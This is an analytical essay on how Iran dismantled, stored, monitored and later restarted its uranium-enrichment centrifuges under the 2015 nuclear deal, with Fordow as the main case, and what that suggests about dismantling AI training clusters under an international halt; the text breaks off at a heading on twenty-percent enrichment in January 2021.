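# Iran's dismantled centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal, their reinstallation, and what they suggest about dismantling AI clusters

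## The 2015 deal, centrifuge plants and the idea of breakout time

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or the 2015 deal, was an agreement that Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, most of them for ten or fifteen years, and the other side lifted sanctions in return. Under the deal, Iran removed about two thirds of the centrifuges it had installed to enrich uranium, along with pipework and electronics that served them, and stored the equipment inside Iran. The deal did not require Iran to destroy the centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitored the stored equipment with seals, cameras and visits.

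Even before the 2015 deal existed, critics were uneasy about taking Iran's centrifuges apart and storing them instead of destroying them. In the U.S. *Senate Hearing 113-677*, from December 2014, a speaker complained that the negotiators were "disconnecting centrifuges rather than destroying them", and doubted that a year's warning would be enough with most of the equipment still in Iran. Iran began to undo the arrangement in 2019, and inspectors recorded when each step happened, so we can now use those dates to tell how much time was gained by dismantling and storing the equipment.

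### What a centrifuge plant does

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split and release energy in a reactor or a bomb. Enrichment means raising that share. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and weapons need at least 90 percent. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to either level, which is the source of most of the trouble over Iran's programme.

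The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1 percent. A centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones collect nearer the middle, so the machine can put out two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. Because a single pass achieves very little, operators join centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage sends its richer gas on to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the one before. In Iran's plants a cascade usually had about 164 to 174 machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that a cascade for reactor fuel differs from one for weapons material in how pipes connect the machines.

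Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units, or SWU. The number of SWU depends on how much uranium the plant processes, how far its uranium-235 share rises, and how much uranium-235 stays in the waste. In the World Nuclear Association's example, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent takes 7.9 SWU if the waste holds 0.25 percent uranium-235, and 8.9 SWU if it holds 0.20 percent. A centrifuge's capacity is the number of SWU it performs in a year. This varies by type, so a count of centrifuges means little on its own. Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, is weak, and its later types (the IR-2m, IR-4, IR-6 and others, together known as advanced centrifuges) each do several times as much work.

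Most of the work of enrichment comes early, because the plant handles less and less uranium as the percentage rises. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the effort needed to reach 90 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). A country with a stock of partly enriched uranium has therefore already done some of the SWU needed for weapons-grade material.

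Centrifuges can't enrich uranium without supporting equipment. Pipework carries the gas from machine to machine, and valves control the flow and let operators close off a part that has failed. Frequency inverters convert mains electricity into current that drives the centrifuge motors at the right speed. A feed station puts gas into the cascades, and a withdrawal station collects the product and the waste. The negotiators therefore included such equipment in the text of the deal, which is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015). It requires Iran to store pipework, valves, frequency inverters and the equipment of one withdrawal station along with the surplus centrifuges. Anyone rebuilding a dismantled cascade has to reinstall this equipment too, and then get everything to work together.

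The World Nuclear Association describes centrifuges as built to run for about 25 years without a break, and says operators cannot simply slow them down or switch them off when demand falls. When demand fell after the Fukushima accident in 2011, commercial plants kept their centrifuges running and sold or stockpiled the surplus, because stopping and restarting is costly. Those firms were trying to protect their finances and needed their machines to last for decades, but a government that wants its capacity back may be quite willing to lose some centrifuges when it stops and restarts them.

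### The three sites

Iran had three enrichment plants when it made the deal, according to *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Two are at Natanz, in central Iran.

The main plant at Natanz (officially the Fuel Enrichment Plant) is the large production site, and its centrifuges are in underground halls. The deal let Iran keep up to 5,060 IR-1s there, in 30 cascades, for ten years, and allowed no other type to produce enriched uranium. Iran stored what it removed in one of the halls, Hall B.

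The Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant, where Iran tests newer designs, is next to it. Before the deal took effect, the pilot plant held a cascade of 164 IR-2m centrifuges and another of 164 IR-4s. The deal let Iran keep testing a few types in small numbers, provided it accumulated no enriched uranium from the tests.

Fordow, the third site, is smaller and lies deep under a mountain near Qom. A US speaker defending the deal recalled that when the negotiations began, Iran was enriching uranium to 20 percent at a plant "that was secret and buried underground", according to remarks published by Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons-related programmes. The deal let Iran keep 1,044 IR-1s in one wing of Fordow but barred it from enriching uranium or keeping any nuclear material there for fifteen years.

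### Breakout time and the choice of one year

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb, starting from the decision to do so. For uranium, analysts usually count 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough, following an IAEA rule of thumb.

After producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the other components and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that these steps would take several months or longer, and former US officials have said about a year. The negotiators focused on the production of the material because it is arguably the hardest and most expensive part, and because it happens in large plants that inspectors visit, while the later work is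 easier to hide.

Estimates of breakout time depend on the number and type of centrifuges, how Iran has connected them, and how much enriched uranium it already holds and at what level. Before an interim agreement in November 2013 froze most of the programme, US estimates were two to three months. Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1s and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas at 20 percent, nearly enough for a bomb if enriched further. Under the 2015 deal the estimate rose to about twelve months, partly because Iran had fewer centrifuges and partly because it could enrich no higher than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level.

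The estimates also involve a good deal of guesswork about how fast Iran could reconnect its cascades for higher enrichment, how many machines would break in the process, and how fast it could install more. Stored centrifuges affect the estimates through the last of these. Analysts have years of IAEA data on the IR-1, and the Arms Control Association cites a 2015 *New York Times* report that the United States has its own IR-1 cascade for testing its figures. There is no comparable public record for the advanced machines.

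*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the first prominent mention of the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore called a year's notice a compromise that the administration would settle for, and said it would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility". The figure was not yet policy. That spring John Kerry, the Secretary of State, told senators that Iran could produce the material for a bomb in about two months. In remarks quoted in The Iran Primer's *Kerry*, he said that six to twelve months would already be "significantly more". By October he described the goal as at least one year, and early in 2015 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called it the six powers' "key red line".

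The one-year standard assumed that other governments would detect a violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, use force before Iran had enough uranium for its first bomb. Critics questioned each step. *The Iran Time Bomb*, an opinion article reprinted by the Bahraini research centre Derasat, points out that once Washington had a sign of cheating, officials would still need to validate it, which would use up some of the available time. Chin and Lincy quote the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it "illusory" that new sanctions could change the mind of Iran's leaders within a year. They conclude that a one-year standard necessarily relies on the threat of military force. This seems right, since twelve months is a short time for economic pressure to work but a long time to prepare an air strike. The year therefore mostly gave governments time to confirm the facts and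 decide whether to bomb. The value of any such delay depends on what the other side is able and willing to do with it.

Breakout time also leaves out secret plants, which US intelligence thought were Iran's more likely route to a bomb, a scenario known as "sneak-out". It doesn't measure intention either. By June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, yet the US State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon.

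### From agreement to breakdown

The chronology below follows the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and the six powers conclude the deal; the UN Security Council endorses it on 20 July |
| 16 January 2016 | The IAEA certifies that Iran has taken the required steps, and sanctions relief begins |
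| 8 May 2018 | The United States withdraws; it later reimposes all the sanctions it had lifted |
| 8 May 2019 | Iran drops the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water |
| 7 July 2019 | Iran announces that it will enrich above 3.67 percent, and reports 4.5 percent the next day |
| 5 September 2019 | Iran drops the limits on advanced centrifuges; within three weeks it is accumulating enriched uranium from them |
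| 5 November 2019 | Iran announces enrichment at Fordow; the IAEA confirms it on 9 November |
| 5 January 2020 | Iran declares itself free of all the deal's operational limits |
| January 2021 | Iran enriches to 20 percent again, under a law passed the month before |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran suspends the deal's additional monitoring |

The deal's limits were already gone, so Iran's implementation effectively ended when the deal's monitoring stopped in February 2021. Ordinary IAEA safeguards, which predate the deal, continued.

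Iran took these steps openly. It generally announced each one beforehand, tied it to the sanctions relief it was not getting, and insisted that it could reverse everything. It timed the steps for political reasons, so a gap of months between two entries in the table may only mean that it was waiting for a reply from Europe or Washington, and doesn't prove that its engineers needed the time.

Iran never stopped enriching uranium at its main Natanz plant under the deal, although people often describe these years as the time when it "resumed enrichment". *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2019) reported on 22 February 2019, less than three months before the first breach, that Iran "has continued the enrichment" of uranium there, at no more than 3.67 percent and with no more than 5,060 IR-1s. The IAEA (2018) had used the same words a year earlier. At Fordow,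 the inspectors found no enrichment and no nuclear material. From 2019, Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, the production of enriched uranium with advanced machines, and enrichment to higher levels: 4.5 percent in 2019, 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. This matters for any estimate of delay because throughout the deal Iran had trained crews, a working feed and withdrawal system and thousands of spinning centrifuges in the same complex as the stored ones, so it never had to start from an idle plant.

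### AI clusters and training runs

An AI cluster is thousands of specialised chips, mounted in racks and joined by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. A training run is the long calculation, often lasting weeks or months, in which the chips use a large amount of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Like centrifuges, the chips are useless for this purpose by themselves and need the network, power supply and cooling around them. Some of the people who propose an international halt to training the most capable AI systems want governments to take clusters apart. If the chips survive, a government or company that changes its mind can put them back. The breakout time for AI is then the time from a decision to break the halt until the prohibited system exists. Iran's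 case interests these people because the country dismantled valuable equipment, left it in storage for years under international inspection, and then brought much of it back into use.

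## What Iran removed, stored or left in place, 2015–2017

Under the 2015 deal, Iran put most of its surplus centrifuges into storage and removed the pipework that had served them. It left several hundred others idle with almost everything still attached, and deliberately ruined one small group. How long a restart would take depends on how each machine was treated. The instructions are in EEAS's *Annex I*, the copy of the deal's nuclear annex that the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) put online.

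Iran began removing centrifuges after 18 October 2015, which the deal called Adoption Day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015) lists what Iran then had installed: 15,420 IR-1s in 90 cascades and 1,008 of the stronger IR-2ms in six cascades at the main Natanz plant, and 2,710 IR-1s at Fordow. Iran was feeding uranium into only 54 of the 90 IR-1 cascades at Natanz (9,156 machines) and four cascades at Fordow, and it had never fed any into the IR-2ms at the main plant.

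### Kept running, stored, idled or disabled

The 5,060 IR-1s that Iran could keep running at the main Natanz plant stayed connected in their 30 cascades. Iran had to move everything else from Hall A, where the centrifuges ran, to Hall B. That meant moving 10,360 IR-1s and all 1,008 IR-2ms, based on the inspectors' earlier count minus the machines that stayed. Both halls are in the same plant, so the stored machines remained close to where they had been installed. Hall B was also meant to hold production equipment later. Under the annex, Iran would start installing infrastructure there after year ten for the IR-8, its most advanced design.

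At Fordow, Iran kept 1,044 IR-1s in six cascades. Four of the cascades kept all their equipment except the pipes that could link one cascade to another. Linking cascades helps an operator enrich to higher levels. Two of the four stood idle and two kept spinning without uranium. Iran was able to restart the machines in these four cascades in November 2019. The other two cascades were for making stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive materials for medicine and industry, in a joint project with Russia. Iran disconnected them from the main uranium feed pipe and stored their pipework at Fordow. It had to remove the plant's other 1,666 machines.

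Iran could finish testing its 164-machine cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s at the pilot plant, but then had to move them to Hall B, along with one cascade of IR-1s. *Uranium*, a chapter in the Harvard Belfer Center's guide to the deal, points out that this kept Iran from experimenting with advanced machines in production-sized cascades for ten years.

The pilot plant's other IR-1 cascade stayed in place, but Iran had to make it unusable. Technicians took out the rotors (the cylinders that spin), injected epoxy resin into the pipes that carried uranium gas, and removed the controls and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling. Hardened resin can't practically be removed from a pipe, so restoring the cascade would require new pipework. Under the deal, Iran similarly filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. But it disabled only 164 centrifuges this way, less than 1 percent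 of the total, and all were of the weakest type.

| Treatment | Machines | What Iran took away | Needed before enriching again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept running at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1s | Nothing | Nothing |
| Left at Fordow with nearly all equipment | 696 IR-1s | Pipes linking the cascades to each other | A supply of uranium gas |
| Converted for isotopes at Fordow | 348 IR-1s | Feed connection and uranium pipework | Pipework from a store at the same site |
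| Moved to storage in Hall B | About 12,200 IR-1s, 1,170 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s | Machines, pipework, valves, sensors and inverters | Reinstallation of all of it |
| Disabled in place at the pilot plant | 164 IR-1s | Rotors, controls and electrical systems; resin in the pipes | New pipework, then reinstallation |

Iran had to remove 13,034 of the 19,138 centrifuges at the main plant and Fordow, or 68 percent, which is the source of the often-quoted "two thirds". The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Comply with the Nuclear Deal* gives a consistent total of 13,000 stored machines.

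Iran's actual output fell by less. *Uranium* puts the cut at about one third of the operating centrifuges, but this seems to include the machines Iran kept at Fordow, which the deal barred from enriching uranium. The number of machines processing uranium fell by nearly half, from about 9,850 to 5,060.

So roughly 8,900 of the 13,000 removed machines had not been enriching anything, but were a reserve that Iran could have brought into use in a crisis. They still mattered for breakout time, because the pre-deal estimate of two to three months was based on Iran using every centrifuge it had installed. The IR-2ms mattered more than their number suggests, because each could do three to five times the work of an IR-1, by the same chapter's estimate.

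### Pipework, inverters and cabling

At the main Natanz plant, Iran had to remove pipework, including the sub-headers (branch pipes that serve a cascade), along with valves, pressure sensors and frequency inverters. It also had to remove the pumps and chemical traps from a withdrawal station that was already out of service.

The list for Fordow is longer. In the wing it had to empty, Iran also removed the stations that fed uranium in and drew it off. Later it had to strip out the electrical cabling, each cascade's control cabinet, the vacuum pumps and the blocks on which the centrifuges stood. Annex I does not mention cabling, control cabinets or mounting blocks for the main plant at Natanz. The wiring and floor fittings in Hall A at Natanz might therefore have stayed in place, while the emptied wing at Fordow was close to a bare hall. The difference suggests that the negotiators worried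 more about Fordow, which is under a mountain, so it is surprising that they left 696 nearly complete machines in its other wing.

Iran stored the pipework and electronics in Hall B with the centrifuges. If these parts survived removal and storage undamaged, Iran would not have to make or import replacements before rebuilding a cascade. Any delay would come mainly from the work of reinstalling the equipment and getting it running.

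### How fast the machines came out

By 15 November 2015, four weeks after Adoption Day, Iran had removed 4,112 IR-1 centrifuges and 160 IR-2ms at Natanz and 258 IR-1s at Fordow. In an analysis excerpted in The Iran Primer's *UN* (2015), David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, calculated that Iran was removing about 147 IR-1s a day at Natanz, faster than they had expected, but only about six IR-2ms. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* puts the rate at nine a day for Fordow, where the removed machines were still in the cascade hall.

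Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA director who had supervised such work elsewhere, was not surprised by the pace. He said in Financial Tribune's *Expert* that once the job becomes routine, it is "not much more difficult than changing a set of tires".

*Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* (Davenport, 2015) reports that none of the machines Iran had removed by then had been enriching uranium. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made the same point about Natanz in the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, November 18*. The inspectors' figures are consistent with this. Natanz had 6,264 IR-1s outside the cascades that Iran was feeding with uranium, so Iran could remove 4,112 without removing any that were enriching. Iran had started with the machines it needed least, and it still had to remove about 4,100 that had been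 enriching.

Politics also affected the pace. In early November a group of hard-line lawmakers complained to President Hassan Rouhani that the dismantling was going too fast. The head of the parliament's commission on the deal then announced that work at Fordow had stopped, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Stops Dismantling Centrifuges After Hard-Line Criticism* (2015). The secretary of Iran's national security council claimed that it had been halted before it began. The inspectors are more reliable on this point because they had counted the machines at the plant, and they found 258 gone. Still, the rate of nine a day at Fordow probably reflects the political dispute in Tehran more than the difficulty of the work.

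Gary Samore, the former White House official who had helped to popularise the one-year standard, thought that how Iran removed its centrifuges would reveal something about its plans. He told The World in October 2015 that technicians would have to remove the machines very carefully if Iran wanted to be able to reinstall them, but could do "a quick and dirty job" if it mainly wanted sanctions relief soon (*Iran starts to dismantle its nuclear infrastructure*).

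The test is sensible, but the removal rates don't show how carefully Iran worked. Albright and his colleagues offered two explanations for the slow removal of the IR-2ms: Iran may have handled them with more care, or it may have only just started on them. Iran removed the remaining 848 within the next 62 days, an average of at least 14 a day, so the early rate was low partly because the work had just begun. Iran still removed them far more slowly than the IR-1s. That might reflect care with its better machines, but with so few to move, Iran also had no need to hurry. It could have removed the IR-1s both quickly and carefully if Kelley is right that the job soon becomes routine. An outsider would have had to watch the technicians, or inspect the machines in Hall B, to know how much care Iran took.

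### What the inspectors confirmed

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the steps required before sanctions relief could begin. The numbers of centrifuges at the main Natanz plant and Fordow were within the limits, and the surplus machines from Natanz, with their pipework, were in Hall B under continuous monitoring. Iran had removed the large IR-2m and IR-4 cascades from the pilot plant and filled the pipes of the disabled cascade with resin. It had also welded the outlet pipes of its remaining test cascades so that enriched and depleted uranium mixed together again, which allowed it to run tests but not keep any product. Iran had removed all nuclear material from Fordow.

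Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges in at most ninety days, or about 145 a day on average, despite the stoppage at Fordow. This rate is a poor guide to how quickly centrifuges can be reinstalled, because a crew rebuilding a cascade also has to make it hold a vacuum and get every machine up to speed.

Iran was not enriching uranium at its main plant on the day the deal took effect. It had stopped feeding uranium into the cascades by 28 October 2015 for an annual stocktaking, and the IAEA reported in February 2016 that enrichment had resumed on 23 January. Continuous enrichment under the deal therefore began in the deal's second week.

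The work at Fordow took a year longer, as the deal allowed. Iran still had to remove the cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps and move all the surplus equipment to Natanz. Murphy (2017), in *Iran sticks to deadline of nuclear deal with centrifuge move*, mentions hundreds of centrifuges among the transfers. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, list surplus equipment from both wings of Fordow. The IAEA's director general, Amano (2017), announced in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* that inspectors had verified the work on 15 January 2017, one day before the deadline.

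### How inspectors watched Hall B

The deal gave the IAEA fifteen years of continuous monitoring over the stored equipment. Inspectors had to be able to confirm that it was still there, and that Iran took machines out only to replace others that had failed. On request, they could enter any relevant building at Natanz every day. Iran also agreed to electronic seals, which signal when someone opens them. According to *Inspections and Monitoring*, another chapter of the Belfer guide, monitoring equipment could send readings to inspectors at the site but not directly to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, which some other countries allow. The agency therefore needed inspectors in Iran, and the deal required Iran to give them long-term visas and a place to work. The IAEA put the cost of all its work under the deal, including wider inspections across the country, at €9.2 million a year.

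Iran also kept its spare parts in Hall B. IR-1s break down fairly often, and the deal let Iran replace a failed machine with a stored one of the same type once inspectors had confirmed the failure. Iran could build new IR-1s only if its stock of spares fell to 500 or below, and then only as fast as machines were failing and without raising the stock above 500.

Iran used the spares clause regularly. In September 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had withdrawn 96 IR-1s from storage since the previous quarterly report, and in November it reported another 48, for a total of 144 in about half a year. The agency also tracked smaller movements. When Iran took two rotors out of storage for isotope experiments, inspectors followed them to a workshop and recorded the day testing began.

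Outsiders saw much less than the inspectors. The agency's reports of February, September and November 2016 each confirm in one sentence that all the stored equipment was still under monitoring, but none gives a total. Albright and Stricker complained that the agency's reporting was generally too sparse for independent experts to judge whether Iran was complying. They also wanted the agency to publish how many complete rotor assemblies Iran had made.

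Seals on Hall B could only protect against the misuse of machines that inspectors knew about. To guard against hidden machines, the deal required Iran to declare its stock of rotor tubes and bellows, which a centrifuge needs to spin, and let inspectors count and number them for twenty years. *Inspections and Monitoring* says the agency still might not be able to verify that Iran had declared every centrifuge. According to the chapter, inspectors would probably do well at declared sites, but the search for secret ones would fall largely to intelligence agencies.

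### Delay and warning

Monitored storage gives other governments both delay and warning, which people often confuse when arguing about the deal. Delay is the time technicians need to carry the machines back, connect them and get the cascade running, whether or not anyone is watching. Warning means knowing that this work has started, which depends on seals, cameras and inspectors.

The time governments have to react is roughly the reinstallation time minus the time they take to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that a cascade takes ten weeks to rebuild. Governments have almost all ten weeks if a seal alerts inspectors on the first day, but only one if nobody is watching and the news gets out in week nine. If the machines are already in place and need only gas, even immediate detection leaves just days before enrichment starts.

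Iran's equipment covered most of this range. The idle cascades at Fordow gave plenty of warning, because inspectors were entitled to visit daily, but hardly any delay. The resin-filled cascade at the pilot plant offered delay even without close supervision. Hall B was supposed to provide both warning and delay. Iran could choose to end the warning by refusing access or switching off cameras, but that would not make reinstallation any faster. Throwing the inspectors out would itself have alarmed other governments, but they would then have had to guess how far the technicians had got.

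### The argument over destroying the surplus

In 2015, critics mostly argued about how long the deal would delay Iran. In the online magazine The Tower, Albright said that Iran should ideally destroy its surplus centrifuges. Otherwise, he said, it could reinstall them and return to its original capacity, with a breakout time of "far less than a year". Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, objected to leaving some 14,000 surplus machines in the country for the same reason, since Iran could have destroyed or exported them.

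They were right about the physical facts. Iran could break the seals on a hall it owned, and it did take machines out of Hall B after 2019. But how much the stored centrifuges could shorten a breakout depends on how quickly Iran could reinstall them. If they had been destroyed, Iran would still have known how to build more, but it would have had to manufacture thousands of centrifuges in workshops that inspectors were also monitoring.

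American officials defended the deal by pointing to the number of centrifuges removed and to the inspections. In January 2017 the U.S. Department of Energy (2017), whose secretary Ernest Moniz had negotiated many of the technical terms, said that the deal had required Iran to dismantle two thirds of its centrifuges and accept "the most rigorous nuclear verification regime ever negotiated". *Uranium* also relies on detection, arguing that Iran was unlikely to risk a breakout at a declared plant for a single bomb because inspectors would quickly notice. This argument doesn't really answer the critics' complaint that governments would have too little time to act once they were warned.

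Neither line of defence explains why the negotiators settled for storage instead of insisting on destruction. Annex I gives no reason either, but some possible reasons can be inferred from its clauses. One is the need for spares. With a large stock of IR-1s in Hall B, Iran had no grounds for making new ones, and *Inspections and Monitoring* warns that the machinery and materials for making centrifuges are hard to control because Iran's missile programme uses many of the same things. But the need for spares doesn't explain the whole arrangement. At the 2016 failure rate, Iran needed about 300 replacements a year, or 3,000 over the decade, and it stored about 12,000 IR-1s, so it could have destroyed more than half of them and still had enough. The IR-2ms at the main plant were not spares, because the deal didn't let Iran run any cascades of that type.

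The deal's time limits are probably a bigger reason Iran was allowed to store centrifuges instead of scrapping them. The cap of 5,060 machines lasted ten years, and *Uranium* says that Iran's confidential plan reportedly had it replacing its working IR-1s with a few thousand IR-2ms or IR-4s by the end of year 13. It would have been odd to make Iran scrap IR-2ms in 2016 that it might lawfully install ten years later.

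Storage also gave Iran a fallback if the other side broke the deal. As The World put it in October 2015, Iran could reinstall its centrifuges if the deal failed, just as the Western powers could reimpose their sanctions. If Iran had destroyed the machines, it would have lost that option, and the government would have had to defend the decision to lawmakers who were already protesting how fast the centrifuges were going into storage.

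## Fordow: machines left in place and restarted within days

In November 2019 Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow, four days after asking inspectors to observe. The 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges that the deal let Iran keep there had been in place since January 2016, so none had to be brought in. Two of the six cascades had been spinning without uranium the whole time.

### From the letter to the first enrichment

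President Hassan Rouhani announced the step on 5 November, saying that Iran had "no other choice", as Davenport (2019) reported in *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal*. The same day, Iran wrote to the IAEA asking for inspectors to be at Fordow the next morning or afternoon. The IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019) records that on 6 November the inspectors found a cylinder of natural uranium gas from the main plant at Natanz connected and ready to feed the two spinning cascades. This first gas was for passivation, in which operators let the corrosive gas react with the inner surfaces of pipes and machines before they start enrichment.

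In its own account on 12 November, Iran's atomic energy organisation, the AEOI (2019), said the cylinder held 2,000 kilograms of gas and described commissioning steps but no construction. Technicians did a final round of vacuum pumping, checked the centrifuges, valves and control systems, started the equipment that collects the product, finished the passivation and then began feeding the cascades.

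Enrichment began on 9 November, according to an IAEA report of March 2020 reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020). The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces New Nuclear Violation* reports that the AEOI's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said on 6 November that Iran had already resumed enrichment with 696 machines. In Davenport's version he said only that Iran would use 696 machines, so he may have been describing a plan. Either way, inspectors in the plant that day saw gas connected to passivate two cascades, or 348 machines. The three-day difference is most of the interval being measured, and a reader who trusted the announcement would conclude that the restart took a day.

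The other four cascades followed in pairs.

| Cascades (348 IR-1s in each pair) | Condition before the restart | Enriching from | Days after the letter of 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning pair | Running without uranium | 9 November 2019 | 4 |
| Idle pair | Complete but not spinning | 25 November 2019 | 20 |
| Isotope pair | Uranium pipework in storage | 22 January 2020 | 78 |

Iran didn't start work on all three pairs on the same day, so the last column isn't a reliable measure of the engineering time for each condition. Iran may have brought the idle pair up second only because the same crew was busy with the first pair.

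### The parts Iran had taken out

The four cascades that restarted in November lacked only the pipes that could link one cascade to another. Iran didn't need those pipes to enrich natural uranium to 4.5 percent, which was all it attempted in 2019, and the gas came from a plant that had never stopped working. The dismantlement at Fordow therefore didn't delay the restart of these 696 machines.

Two of the four cascades were still spinning in 2019 because a project to make stable isotopes was never finished. The annex, as published by the EEAS, let the pair spin until Iran and Russia had converted two further cascades for that project, and then required the pair to stop. Nearly four years later, the IAEA still described those further two as cascades "to be modified". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Conversion of Fordow* also concluded that little of the site had been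 converted. Had the isotope work gone to plan, all four cascades would have been standing still in November 2019, and Iran would have had to bring every machine up to speed first. It is hard to say how many days that would have added, but the idle pair's sixteen extra days are probably an upper limit.

The two isotope cascades came closest to a reinstallation at Fordow. To enrich with them, Iran had to reconnect them to the main feed pipe and refit their uranium pipework, which had been in storage. The only line left in place was the one that kept them under vacuum. Neither cascade had held uranium gas before, so in January 2020 Iran gained two production cascades that it had not been using even before the deal.

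It is unclear when that work began. On 6 November Kamalvandi still said that the 348 machines would make isotopes. If he meant it, Iran reconnected them in eleven weeks or less. The work could have been much quicker, since the pair was enriching 17 days after Iran declared itself free of all the deal's operational limits on 5 January. But in the UN Security Council's copy of the March 2020 report, the IAEA stated that it had seen no change connected with that declaration, so we can't assume the work began then. According to the same report, Iran had taken some centrifuges and equipment out of storage for use at Fordow and the pilot plant, but the report doesn't list them. They may have included the missing pipework, and some presumably went to a small isotope experiment in the same wing, where inspectors counted 13 additional IR-1s at the end of February.

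Even in the slowest of these cases, the machines were already bolted down, wired and under vacuum. We therefore can't infer from these cases how long it takes to bring a centrifuge back from Hall B, mount it and build a cascade around it.

### Work before the announcement

The four days are counted from a letter, and Iran had surely decided to restart Fordow before writing it. Iran was breaching the deal on a timetable of about sixty days. The previous breach came on 5 September, so the AEOI had known for two months that Rouhani would want something to announce in early November. The AEOI dated his order to 6 November, and that day a cylinder holding two tonnes of gas arrived from another site and technicians connected it. Iran must have arranged at least the filling and transport beforehand.

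Other preparations would have left little trace. Inspectors could enter Fordow daily and would have noticed uranium in the plant or a crew fitting new pipes. But Iran was allowed to maintain the machines, so inspectors had less reason to record a technician testing valves or replacing a faulty sensor. Four days is therefore a good estimate of how much notice other governments got, but the technical work may have taken longer.

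The notice was as good as monitoring can provide, because inspectors were at the site, at Iran's invitation, before any enrichment took place. Even so, the European and US responses came after enrichment had begun. The foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom and the EU's foreign policy chief issued their joint statement on 11 November, two days after enrichment began, by Davenport's account. On 18 November, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that from 15 December the United States would end the sanctions waiver that had let foreign partners help convert Fordow. Force would not have been an easy alternative, because US military officials had said that a strike would have difficulty destroying a plant under a mountain.

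The four days were the time it took to restart the machines, not a breakout time. The cascades were starting from natural uranium, and Davenport estimated that all 696 machines contributed about 15 percent of Iran's enrichment capacity at the time. The Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves* called the step a serious escalation but no near-term threat in itself. Iran then held about 372 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and would have needed about 1,050 kilograms as raw material for one bomb.

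### What officials had predicted

Iranian officials had been saying publicly for two years that they could restart Fordow quickly. In August 2017 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the AEOI, told state television that Iran could resume enrichment to 20 percent "in at most five days", according to RFE/RL's *Salehi Says Iran Could Resume Uranium Enrichment In Five Days* (2017). According to *Iran can resume 20%-enrichment in 5 days* (2017), from the state news agency IRNA, he added that Iran had deliberately kept the plant in a condition that made this possible and called its preservation a strong point of the deal.

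That November he was more specific, saying that Iran could start two cascades at Fordow within four days and two more "within a week or two", as Majidyar (2017) translated his remarks in *Iran*. By March 2018 the promised time had shrunk again, and Kamalvandi said that Iran could enrich to 20 percent in less than 48 hours, as Majidyar (2018) reported in *AEIO spokesman*. Nothing at the plant explains the shorter time, but Donald Trump was threatening to leave the deal, and promising a faster restart made Iran's own threat stronger.

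Salehi's detailed forecast predicted the sequence well. Two cascades started four days after the letter, and two more started 16 days after that, slightly outside the two weeks he had forecast. But he had been talking about enriching to 20 percent, and in 2019 Iran stopped at 4.5 percent, so events matched his forecast only on getting the machines to work. Nobody tested his 48-hour claim.

Rouhani had gone further than either of them. In August 2017 he told parliament that if the United States returned to coercion, Iran would be in a more advanced position than before the negotiations "within hours and days". This was untrue of the programme as a whole. Iran had held more than 7,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas in 2013, by the Arms Control Association's count, and six months after its first breach of the deal it still had only a small fraction of that. Salehi was describing particular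 cascades that his staff had kept ready, but Rouhani's claim covered the stockpile and some 13,000 machines in storage, which Iran could not have restored in a week however ready Fordow was.

### Twenty percent, January 2021

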